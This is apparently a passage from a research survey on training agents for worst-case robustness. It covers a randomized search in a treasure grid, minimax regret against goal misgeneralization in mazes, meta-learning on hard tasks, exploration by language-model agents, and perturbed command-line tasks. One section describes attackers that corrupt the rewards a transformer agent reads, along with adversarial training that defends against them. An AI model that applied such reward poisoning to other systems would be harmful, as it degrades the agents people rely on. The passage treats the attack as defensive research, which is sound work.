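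The experiment used $m=10$ seeds to estimate the worst case of each set of weights. The treasure position with the lowest total reward determined the score, which corresponds to $q=\infty$. Training thus maximized an estimate of worst-case performance $J_{\text{worst}}$.

### How well an agent can do in this grid

Von Oswald and colleagues show the agents' returns only as curves. The limits and example routes below show what good performance would be. They are calculated from the rules of the task, not taken from the paper.

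Suppose the agent first reaches the treasure on step $t$, and the shortest path to it has $d$ steps. The first run returns $1.1-0.1t$. An agent that then goes straight to the treasure collects $1.1-0.1d$ in the second run, so the total is

$$2.2-0.1(t+d).$$

The agent reaches the 24 cells on different steps, so $t$ averages at least 12.5 over all cells. The average of $d$ is 100/24, or about 4.17. The average return therefore cannot exceed about 0.53.

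A deterministic agent's worst case cannot exceed −0.4. A route that reaches all the cells takes at least 24 steps. If it takes exactly 24, the last cell has the same color as the start in a chessboard coloring, so its distance $d$ from the start is at least 2. If it takes longer, $t$ is at least 25 for the last cell and $d$ is at least 1. In both cases $t+d$ is at least 26. Leaving a cell out of the first run is worse, because the agent then collects −2.5 in that run and at most 1 in the next.

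A randomized agent can do better in the worst case than a deterministic one, but its worst case cannot exceed its average over all cells, which is at most 0.53. The worst case cannot quite reach 0.53, because the agent's first move always leads to one of the two cells next to the start, and the treasure may be somewhere else. Averaging over only the other 22 cells lowers the limit to about 0.50.

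An example with two routes shows how much of this a simple mixture can achieve. For each cell, the table lists the step on which route A reaches it, followed by the step for route B.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | 20 / 24 | 19 / 17 | 18 / 16 | 15 / 9 | 14 / 8 |
| y = 3 | 21 / 23 | 22 / 18 | 17 / 15 | 16 / 10 | 13 / 7 |
| y = 2 | 24 / 22 | 23 / 19 | 10 / 14 | 11 / 11 | 12 / 6 |
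| y = 1 | 1 / 21 | 2 / 20 | 9 / 13 | 8 / 12 | 7 / 5 |
| y = 0 | start | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 4 |

Each route also has a mirror image, in which the agent moves up wherever it would have moved right, and so on.

| Agent | Average return | Expected return in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Row-by-row sweep | 0.53 | −1.0 |
| Always route A | 0.53 | −0.4 |
| Route A or its mirror image, by coin toss | 0.53 | 0.0 |
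| Route A, route B or one of their mirror images, equally likely | 0.53 | 0.3 |
| Upper limit for any agent | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Route A illustrates Proposition 1. Its worst cells are (0, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 3), while those of its mirror image are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). No cell is worst for both, so choosing between them by coin toss must give a worst case better than −0.4. Route B's worst case on its own is −0.6, which is worse than route A's, but adding route B to the mixture raises the mixture's worst case from 0.0 to 0.3. Route B reaches the far corner early, which makes up for route A's late arrival there.

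All these agents have the best possible average, so the task creates little conflict between average and worst-case performance. A task with an uneven prior would be a harder test.

An agent that never reaches a certain cell in either run scores −5.0 when the treasure is there. For example, if an agent follows route A but always stops just before the last cell, its average falls only from 0.53 to about 0.34, while its worst case falls from −0.4 to −5.0. An agent trained on average return can therefore have a respectable average and still never find the treasure in one of the cells.

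### What the agents learned

The agent trained on average return followed a single path, although it received a new seed for every run. The agent trained on its worst case took different routes with different seeds. Its average return was close to the first agent's, and its return in the worst cell was far higher. Despite searching at random, it used what it had found, and went directly to the treasure in the second run with every seed that the paper illustrates.

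Von Oswald and colleagues also calculated the randomized agent's average time to first reach each cell, and found that these times are fairly even across the grid. If they were perfectly even, with an average $t$ of 12.5 for every cell, the expected return would be 0.85 in a cell next to the start and 0.15 in the far corner, so an agent could raise its worst case further by reaching the far corner sooner and nearby cells later.

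Training on worst-case regret would have the opposite effect, pushing the agent to visit the cells near the start sooner. Someone who knew the grid could collect $2.2-0.2d$, so the agent's regret is $0.1(t-d)$. With perfectly even times, regret is highest in the cells next to the start, at 1.15, and falls to 0.45 in the far corner.

Von Oswald and colleagues needed about 10 or more seeds per evaluation ($m$) for the agent to have both a near-optimal average and good performance in its worst cell. Training rewards variety only if it evaluates enough seeds together, as the coin toss between route A and its mirror image shows. The coin toss has a true worst case of 0.0, but a single seed produces only one route, and the worst cell on that route always returns −0.4. An agent that always follows route A gets the same score, so training with one seed does not favor the coin toss. With two seeds,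 both give the same route half of the time, and the average score is −0.2. With ten seeds, it is about −0.02, close to the true value.

### Seeds in networks trained on the average

In all three tasks, the networks trained on average performance did not use their seeds. This result is not necessary in theory, because in many tasks, including the grid, a network can randomize without making its average performance worse.

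In some later experiments, language models trained to do well on average learned to use random input. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained language models to produce new examples of a pattern, such as three mutually connected points in a network that the model had memorized. They put a string of random characters before each training example and a new one before each test. The models then produced varied and often correct examples even when they always chose the most probable next symbol. In some tests this worked better than the usual method of drawing each symbol at random.

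Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why a meaningless string has this effect, and it is unclear whether it would work with realistic data. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar method that adds random noise to parts of a language model's input while training it on several correct answers to the same question. A model that uses the noise to choose an answer can have the same expected loss as one that ignores it. Here, training produced the model that uses the noise.

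The training data probably explain part of the difference. In both language-model experiments, the data contain many acceptable outputs for essentially the same request, whereas each recall question has only one correct answer. This explanation is less clear for the grid, where many routes also perform equally well on average, yet the agent settled on one.

A language model can give varied answers and still perform badly in its worst case, because its answers may fail on the same inputs under every random seed. Neither of the model's training objectives penalizes these shared failures. The grid agent's worst-case objective does, which gives the agent a reason to choose routes that compensate for each other.

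### Separating randomness from the objective

The agent that performed well in the worst case differed from an ordinary deterministic agent in two ways. It was trained on worst-case instead of average performance, and its seed varied. To separate the effects of these two differences, von Oswald and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed seed.

| | Trained on average return | Trained on the worst cell |
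|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Follows one path | Did not train properly |
| New seed for each run | Follows one path and performs about the same | Varies its route and does far better in its worst cell |

The deterministic agent trained on the worst cell never learned the task well, although von Oswald and colleagues tried several settings of the training method. The experiment therefore lacks its most important comparison and can't show directly how much of the improvement comes from the objective and how much from the randomness.

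The limit of −0.4 fills part of this gap. No deterministic agent can do better than −0.4 in its worst cell, so a better worst-case result requires randomness. Any improvement up to that limit could have come from a better deterministic route. The trained agent very probably exceeds the limit. To fall below it in the far corner, the agent would have to take more than 18 steps on average to get there, which would not fit well with its fairly even first-visit times and near-optimal average.

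The failed agent also suggests that randomness may make training easier. Suppose a deterministic agent never reaches two of the cells. Its worst case is −5.0, and it stays at −5.0 if the agent learns to reach one of them, so the score doesn't reflect the improvement. If the agent instead has ten seeds that miss different cells, missing a cell with only one seed lowers the expected return there by about half a point, and smaller improvements become visible in the score. Von Oswald and colleagues do not test this explanation. One test would be to train the deterministic agent on a softer objective, such as its mean return over the worst three cells, and see whether it finds a route like route A.

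A fair comparison between two trained agents would also need several training runs of each. Von Oswald and colleagues average their recall and coloring results over five training runs and report negligible differences between runs. They do not state how many runs they made for the grid. They also searched for good training settings and used the best ones they found. One successful agent is enough to show that a transformer can learn to randomize its search from a worst-case objective alone. How reliably this happens is unknown, and one of the four agents in this small grid did not train properly, so success can't be assumed.

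## Experiments that train agents on the hardest tasks of larger families

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared domain randomization with minimax regret training on a task in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse can do very well by ignoring the cheese and going to that corner. Von Oswald and colleagues could try all 24 treasure positions, but there are too many mazes to try them all, so minimax regret training has to find the difficult ones during training.

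A mouse that navigates well but goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has learned the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. This failure is visible only in revealing mazes, where the cheese is away from the corner.

### Why training on the average can leave the wrong goal in place

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this situation. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Revealing mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes and a share $\beta$ of the mazes the agent meets later. In each revealing maze, an agent that pursues the corner perfectly can fall short of the best return by more than $C$. Because training is never perfect, also suppose it may produce any agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

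Theorem 1 concerns training on the average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of the agents that training may produce pursues the corner in every maze, and in later use it satisfies

$$\sum_e p_{\text{use}}(e)\,V(\pi,e)\;<\;\max_{\pi'}\sum_e p_{\text{use}}(e)\,V(\pi',e)-\beta C,$$

where $p_{\text{use}}$ is the prior over the mazes it meets then. The proof is short. In ordinary mazes, going to the corner costs nothing. In a revealing maze it costs at most 1, so the average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. With 1% revealing mazes and a tolerance of 0.01, for example, training may produce an agent that ignores the cheese completely. If all later mazes are revealing and $C$ is 0.8, this agent's average return is more than 0.8 below the best.

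Theorem 2 concerns minimax regret training. If an agent's highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then

$$\sum_e p'(e)\,V(\pi,e)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}\sum_e p'(e)\,V(\pi',e)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every prior }p'.$$

Agents in this theorem know which maze they are in, so some agent has no regret in any maze. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and so is its average regret under any prior.

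The comparison between the theorems is a little uneven, because requiring a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze is much stricter than requiring an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning as the rarity bound, an average of $\varepsilon$ allows a regret of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in the revealing mazes. Theorem 1 also shows only that the wrong goal can survive training, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

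### Finding the revealing mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze on 15-by-15 grids. They varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only in revealing mazes.

| | Most training mazes | Revealing mazes | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
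| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent needs keys to open chests. If keys are scarce in training, it can learn to collect as many as possible, which wastes time when there are only three chests.

Agents trained by domain randomization learned the wrong goal when the shares were smaller than those in the last column. They did well in ordinary mazes, but in revealing mazes they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. Much longer training helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

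The two regret-based methods both keep a collection of mazes in which the agent's regret is high:

- Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between two activities. It draws new mazes from the training prior and estimates the agent's regret in them, or it trains the agent on mazes from the collection and updates their estimates. Mazes with higher regret replace those with lower regret. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the agent trains only on mazes from the collection.
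- ACCEL does the same, and also makes small random changes to the mazes it has just used for training. It adds the changed mazes to the collection if the agent's regret in them is high.

Mazes that reveal that the agent has learned the wrong goal are rare under the prior, but once PLR draws one, it keeps the maze in its collection as long as the agent keeps failing in it. ACCEL can also add variations of the maze to the collection. When such mazes made up 1% of the prior, every regret-based method tested taught the agent the right goal in Cheese in the Corner, while domain randomization failed to.

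ACCEL with exact regret did best, remaining robust in all three environments at every positive share of revealing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. The random changes in these tests could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one, so ACCEL had to find its first revealing maze by chance. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL worked even with no revealing mazes in the training prior.

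Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each maze. A special program computed it in these experiments, but most real tasks have no such program. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests.

This happens because an agent seldom opens all three chests by luck. Suppose it has never opened more than one of them in a certain maze and now always opens one. Its estimated regret is then zero, although it could have opened two more chests, so ACCEL discards the maze. Ordinary mazes have many chests, so lucky runs are more common there and the estimates are higher. This bias affected PLR less, probably because PLR does not produce more of the mazes that the estimate ranks too highly.

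These results are averages over 256 revealing mazes, so they can hide very poor performance in a few of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents that were trained with better methods, or that saw revealing mazes more often in training, succeeded in more of the positions.

The mouse's input at every step shows the whole maze, including the cheese, and its network has no memory of earlier steps, so the mouse is not an exploring agent. The experiments are good evidence about the training objective, but they don't show whether the objective would lead an agent to search at random.

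### Regret that training cannot remove

An agent that has to search a maze for cheese cannot avoid regret, because an agent that knew the maze would go straight to the cheese. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses the term "regret stagnation" for the problem this causes in minimax regret training.

One example combines two kinds of maze. In a T-maze, the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is, and collects 1 if it guesses correctly and −1 otherwise. In an ordinary maze, it can find the goal and collect up to 0.9. An agent that always turns left in the T-maze has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right. Choosing at random lowers the expected regret to 1 wherever the goal is, and no agent can guarantee less. In an ordinary maze, the regret is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never finds the goal. Once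 the agent has learned to choose at random in T-mazes, a method that selects the mazes with the highest regret will therefore select only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent can then fail to find the goal in every ordinary maze and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to agents that cannot see which environment they are in, and the same problem appears there. The guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the unavoidable regret in later use. If the agent later meets only ordinary mazes that it could solve perfectly, that difference is 1, so the guarantee allows it to lose more than the 0.9 it could have collected.

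Beukman and colleagues propose a repair called ReMiDi, which works in rounds:

1. It trains the agent on the environments with the highest regret, as usual.
2. It sets these environments aside and keeps the agent's behavior fixed in every situation that can arise in them.
3. It trains the agent on the highest-regret environments among those that the agent can tell apart from the ones set aside.
4. It repeats the last two steps with the remaining environments.

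In theory, no round raises worst-case regret or the highest regret among the remaining environments. The proof assumes that training continues in every round until neither the agent nor the selection of environments can improve. In practice, Beukman and colleagues stop each round after a fixed number of steps and run only a few rounds.

One experiment compared ReMiDi with PLR in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent gains 1 for choosing the correct lever and loses 1 for choosing any other. In some environments the agent can see which lever is correct. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the gains and losses are ten times as large. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden has an expected regret of about 19.7, while choosing wrongly when it is visible has a regret of only 2. As expected, PLR trained almost entirely on environments with hidden answers, and its agent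 failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, both agents chose correctly about once in 64 attempts.

Either agent could have produced that last result without guessing at random. If every lever is equally likely to be correct, an agent that always pulls the same one also succeeds once in 64 attempts. To distinguish it from an agent that guesses at random, a tester would have to look at the success rate for each lever separately. Random guessing lowers worst-case regret only slightly here, from 20 to about 19.7, whereas in the T-maze the coin toss cuts it in half.

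ReMiDi also did far better than PLR with simulated walking robots when the methods could select environments where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action. In the normal walking task, a four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi had an average return of 257, compared with −50 for PLR. Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to contain a lot of unavoidable regret, and they note that such regret has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that an agent could often do well in all environments at once. Another is that researchers used rough estimates of regret. The estimate that failed in Keys and Chests would help with the T-mazes only if the agent had never guessed correctly there.

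The objection is more serious for exploring agents, because they nearly always have some unavoidable regret, and the amount can vary a lot between environments. ReMiDi can help these agents only once their observations have ruled out the environments set aside. In the treasure grid, if regret is highest for a few cells near the start, ReMiDi could improve the search of the other cells only after the agent had checked all of those few. The method also needs to know which observations are possible in which environments, which is hard to work out in a large family.

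### Agents that adapt to an unknown task

Before the mouse experiments, researchers had trained meta-learning agents on their hardest tasks. Task-robust MAML (2020) concentrated on the single worst task in supervised learning, and AdMRL (2020) did the same in reinforcement learning. DiAMetR (2022) dealt with the related problem of tasks that become more or less common after training. Greenberg and colleagues instead used the tail mean, which is the average performance over the worst share of tasks, such as the worst 5%.

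The obvious way to train an agent for the hardest tasks is to run it on a batch of tasks and learn only from those with the lowest returns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, learning only from the runs with the lowest returns can push the agent in the wrong direction. A change in the agent's behavior changes how likely each run is, and thus which runs count among the worst, and common training methods do not account for this correctly. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this problem disappears when the method selects the worst tasks instead of the worst runs, because the agent's behavior does not affect which task it gets.

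However, this simple method discards most of its data, since only one task in 20 contributes to learning when it trains on the worst 5%. On a simulated running cheetah of varying body mass, its agent earned an average reward of 38 in the worst 5% of tasks, compared with 1,072 for an agent trained for average performance. Von Oswald and colleagues' deterministic agent, which never learned its grid properly, was also trained only on the worst case. Worst-case objectives can evidently make learning much harder, although the causes may differ.

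Greenberg and colleagues' main method, RoML, changes which tasks the agent receives and then learns from all of them. It starts by drawing tasks from the prior. After each batch, it identifies the tasks with the lowest returns, normally a fifth of the batch, and adjusts the distribution so that similar tasks become more common. RoML uses weights to correct for this oversampling of hard tasks, so that it targets the worst share of tasks under the original prior and does not drift towards a single extreme task.

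A navigation task with a slippery bridge shows how RoML changes an agent's behavior. The agent can cross an abyss by a short bridge, where rain makes its steps less accurate, or take a longer, safer route. It does not know how hard it is raining. VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement learning method that trains for average return, learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell. With RoML added, it took the long route. Its return in the worst 1% of weather conditions rose, and its average return remained competitive. Part of the improvement came from avoiding the bridge, where the agent would have needed to know the weather. That is sensible when exploration is dangerous, but it is not a better way of exploring.

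RoML also improved the mean return over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments with simulated robots, where Greenberg and colleagues added it to VariBAD or to another method, PEARL. The size of the gain varied a great deal:

| Robot and what varies | Original method | With RoML |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, body mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Humanoid, body mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping (VariBAD) | 1,365 | 1,368 |
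| Cheetah, ten physical properties (PEARL) | 1,140 | 1,141 |

The gains in the last two rows are smaller than the variation between training runs. Average return over all tasks rose slightly in five of the 18 experiments, so training on hard tasks does not always reduce it.

The comparison also included PAIRED, which selects environments by regret. It did much worse than VariBAD, scoring 438 on the cheetah of varying mass. This result is weak evidence against regret as an objective, because PAIRED was not designed for agents that adapt to a task over several attempts, and Greenberg and colleagues kept the settings from its original experiments.

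RoML needs a description of the task family in a few adjustable numbers. If the distribution it adjusts has only one peak, RoML cannot concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks at once, such as very light and very heavy robots. Mazes would be even harder to describe with a few numbers, and ACCEL avoids the need to do so by making small changes to them.

### Training against corrupted rewards

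An opponent can also interfere with what the agent learns about the environment without changing the environment itself. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studied transformers that explore with fixed weights and learn from the rewards in their input. An attacker changed the rewards the agent saw in up to 40% of steps, but the agent's score used the true rewards.

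AT-DPT builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action from a record of earlier steps. AT-DPT trains on 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the agent's true reward and are penalized for changing the observed rewards too much. Training alternates between the attackers and the agent, which learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record.

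The tests included five-armed slot machines and two navigation tasks. In a five-by-five grid called Darkroom2, the agent sees only its own position and must find the better of two goals, which give rewards of 1 and 2 per step. In Miniworld, a three-dimensional room, the agent must use small camera images and rewards to work out which of four colored boxes is the right one. The table gives each agent's result without an attacker and then with one trained against that type of agent, at a corruption rate of 40%.

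| | Slot machines, regret (lower is better) | Darkroom2, return | Miniworld, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5, then 59.4 | 306.8, then 143.5 | 110.0, then 70.2 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0, then 24.2 | 267.4, then 242.2 | 112.7, then 104.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7, then 94.3 | – | – |

In Darkroom2, the attacker reduced DPT's return by more than half and AT-DPT's by less than a tenth. Without an attacker, AT-DPT's return was about 13% lower than DPT's. If each agent faces its own attacker in a fraction $q$ of runs, AT-DPT has the higher average return when $q$ exceeds about 0.29. In Miniworld, AT-DPT's return without an attacker was not visibly lower, although the results varied too much between repetitions to rule out a small reduction.

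One attack in Darkroom2 suggests how the training helps. The attacker raised the better goal's reward from 2 to 3, a value that DPT had never encountered. In response, the agent stayed in a low-reward cell. After another round of training, it went to the better goal despite the change.

AT-DPT is less reliable against kinds of attackers it has not trained against. In the slot-machine task, a version trained against fixed changes to each arm's rewards had a regret of 88 against an attacker that adapted to the agent's past actions. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but raised regret without an attacker from about 14 to 21. Training on random corruption gave much less protection than training on corruption by an attacker.

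This study considers the worst case only over corruptions. The tasks still come from a fixed prior, so the agent could do badly on a rare task. Training also requires someone to supply the best action for every situation, and performance fell when some of those actions were wrong.

Randomness cannot explain the improvement, because DPT and AT-DPT both draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. Thompson sampling is also randomized, but it did worst of the three under attack. Its random choices depend on estimates that the attacker can distort.

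### Exploration from reward alone

None of the methods described so far gives the agent a separate reward for exploring. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked when an agent trained only to collect reward will explore anyway. They proposed three conditions: the same environment recurs often enough for information to be useful later, the agent can remember what it found, and training takes later rewards into account.

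Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, was trained to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier steps. In one task, it chose among three slot machines. In the other, it crossed a small frozen lake with holes to find a goal, and earned more for arriving sooner. A score of 0 corresponds to an agent that acts at random, and 1 to an agent that knows the environment.

When the same environment lasted for 30 episodes on average, the model scored 0.67 on the lake and 0.70 with the slot machines, where Thompson sampling scored 0.61. These scores depended on the model's memory. With room for only 32 tokens in memory, the units in which the model reads its record, the slot-machine score fell to about zero. On the lake, where episodes are longer, reducing the record from 1,024 to 256 tokens lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

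Scores also fell to about zero when every episode used a new environment. An agent can score this low while still exploring, so the score is not enough to conclude that the agent stops exploring, as Rentschler and Roberts suggest. Thompson sampling continues to explore under these conditions, and it also scored about zero because nothing it learns in one episode is useful in the next.

The third condition mattered less. With slot machines, the model performed about as well when training counted only the current episode's reward. But on the lake, ignoring later episodes lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesize that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its record, somewhat like random draws from the range of plausible rewards. Taking the action with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling, so they call this pseudo-Thompson sampling.

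The model's first choices varied between trials in the same environment and became more uniform as it gained experience. But each trial began with a different record of randomly generated episodes, which may explain all of the variation. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value always makes the same choice given the same record. If an operator starts every run with an empty record, an adversary who knows the agent can predict its first choice. An adversary who also sets the rewards can predict every later choice and make the agent lose as badly as any other deterministic agent.

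A secret random record could act as a seed, but training on average reward would give the agent no incentive to use it well, because such training does not favor choices that compensate for each other's failures. On the lake, some runs never found the goal, and in others the agent found it early by luck and stopped exploring. In some runs, the agent wasted most of its steps walking into walls. An average score of 0.67 can include several complete failures.

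The treasure-grid agent that von Oswald and colleagues trained on average return met all three conditions. It learned to explore, but always followed the same path.

### Choosing tasks and randomizing solve different problems

In the mouse's mazes, one deterministic agent can be perfect in every maze, so randomizing cannot help, and the training method only has to find the mazes where the current agent still fails. No agent can be perfect in the T-maze or the treasure grid, and randomizing spreads the unavoidable losses more evenly. Minimax regret training can thus get stuck on the same environments where an agent needs to randomize.

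| | What training concentrates on | Role of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Mazes with high regret | Not needed, since the agent sees the maze |
| Beukman and colleagues | High regret first, then the remaining environments | Needed where the answer is hidden, but not tested separately |
| Greenberg and colleagues | Tasks with the lowest returns | Not tested |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues | Rewards corrupted by a trained attacker | Present with and without the special training |
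| Rentschler and Roberts | Average reward | Variety between trials with different random records |
| Von Oswald and colleagues | The worst of 24 treasure positions | A seed selects the route, and the worst case very probably depends on it |

The improvements in the first four rows come from the tasks the agents trained on. Only the treasure grid provides evidence that an agent learned to randomize its exploration because training penalized its worst case, and even there the comparison with a deterministic agent is incomplete.

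A larger test could combine the two approaches by using ACCEL to select mazes in which the agent does not see the cheese. It would do this for two groups of agents, one with a new random seed in each run and one with a fixed seed. Each evaluation of a maze would need several runs with different seeds, as in the treasure grid, whereas Greenberg and colleagues ran each task in a batch only once.

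## Tests of language-model agents in unfamiliar and adversarial settings

The networks in the grid and the mazes were small, and each was trained for a single family of environments. Large language models start an unfamiliar task with broad knowledge, and they become agents when developers let them choose actions in text and read the results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether such agents explore, and whether they can be unpredictable when an opponent would benefit from guessing their next move. These studies test separate parts of the problem, mostly with agents that were rewarded for average performance in training. None of them repeats the grid-world design by training a language model on its worst environment, with a new random seed in each run, and comparing it with one trained on average reward.

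### Learning from a failed attempt

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that language models did not explore reliably without substantial help, as cited in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, Schmied and colleagues described one common failure as greediness, where a model settles on the best action among the few it has tried.

Jiang and colleagues then trained agents to explore with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and its earlier attempts and reflections become part of the input for the next one. After training, the agent adapts only through this text. Training maximizes the expected reward from the whole series,

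$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_0+\gamma g_1+\gamma^2g_2\right],$$

where $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the rewards from the three attempts and $\gamma$ is normally 0.6. The series ends as soon as an attempt succeeds.

An invented example shows why this favors exploration. A hasty agent succeeds on half of its tasks at the first attempt and never succeeds later. A patient agent uses its first attempt to gather information, so it succeeds on only 20% of tasks at first, but it solves 90% of the rest on its second attempt. If a success is worth 1, the hasty agent scores higher under training on single attempts (0.5 to 0.2), while the patient agent scores higher under LaMer's objective (0.63 to 0.5). With $\gamma=0.3$, the hasty agent would again score higher (0.5 to 0.42).

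The model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, of which GiGPO did best. LaMer updated the weights the same way as GiGPO and used the same number of attempts per update, but it took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt and within three attempts.

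| | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The GiGPO agent solved 73.4% of the Webshop shopping tasks at its first attempt and 75.2% within three attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 73.4% chance of success, it would have solved 98% within three, so it must have failed on nearly the same quarter of the tasks each time. When LaMer's agent failed at its first attempt in Webshop, it succeeded at the second about half of the time, compared with less than 5% for GiGPO. However, LaMer did worse than GiGPO at the first attempt in both Webshop and MineSweeper, so an operator who gets only one attempt there would be better off with GiGPO.

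Some of LaMer's advantage has little to do with unknown environments. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the agent can only learn from plans that failed. The reflections were most useful in this game, where leaving them out reduced success from 55.9% to 34.8%. In all three tasks, keeping only the reflections worked slightly better than keeping both the reflections and the record of the attempts.

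LaMer kept its lead on harder boards, by 10 percentage points in Sokoban with the most boxes and by 5 in MineSweeper with the most mines. Jiang and colleagues also tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. They trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on those and two others. On the two new chores, LaMer raised success from 58.1% to 81.0% for cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% for putting away two objects.

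The average score over all six chores was about 71% with ordinary training and 85% with LaMer. Putting away two objects was the worst chore for both, at about 35 points below the average in each case. LaMer therefore raised average and worst-case performance by similar amounts, at least at this coarse level, where each chore's score is itself an average over many tasks.

LaMer's agent also varied its actions more between runs of the same task than the ordinarily trained agent did, but less than the model before training. LaMer's objective is an average over tasks, so it does not train the runs to compensate for each other's failures.

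### When a familiar method stops working

An agent can know a task well and still fail when its environment changes. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. Its program, AGNI, identifies an assumption that a successful run relied on and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. For example, if the agent saved its results in a certain directory, AGNI may make that directory read-only. The instructions and grading stay the same, and the agent has to discover the change for itself. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once.

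AGNI resembles a mild oblivious adversary, since it does not search for the most damaging change. It also targets the habits of GPT-5.5, even when another agent is being tested. But these habits are common among agents, which encountered the changed component in more than 90% of runs in each of the three sets of tasks. Similarly, the mazes that defeated one of Ruderman and colleagues' agents also defeated others.

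On the first set, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On the other two sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The table shows percentage success rates on the first set.

| | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
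| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |

AGNI selects changes that break a working solution, so some drop in scores was inevitable, and the results don't measure how often ordinary software changes will cause trouble. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones, so a good average in the familiar environment was a poor guide to how well an agent recovers from changes.

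When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the agents what had changed, the agents regained 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change. The agents also had to revise their strategy after noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker agents more often repeated the failed approach.

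Singh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of tasks, keeping the training sets the same size, and tested it on new tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
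| Original and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| The same, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

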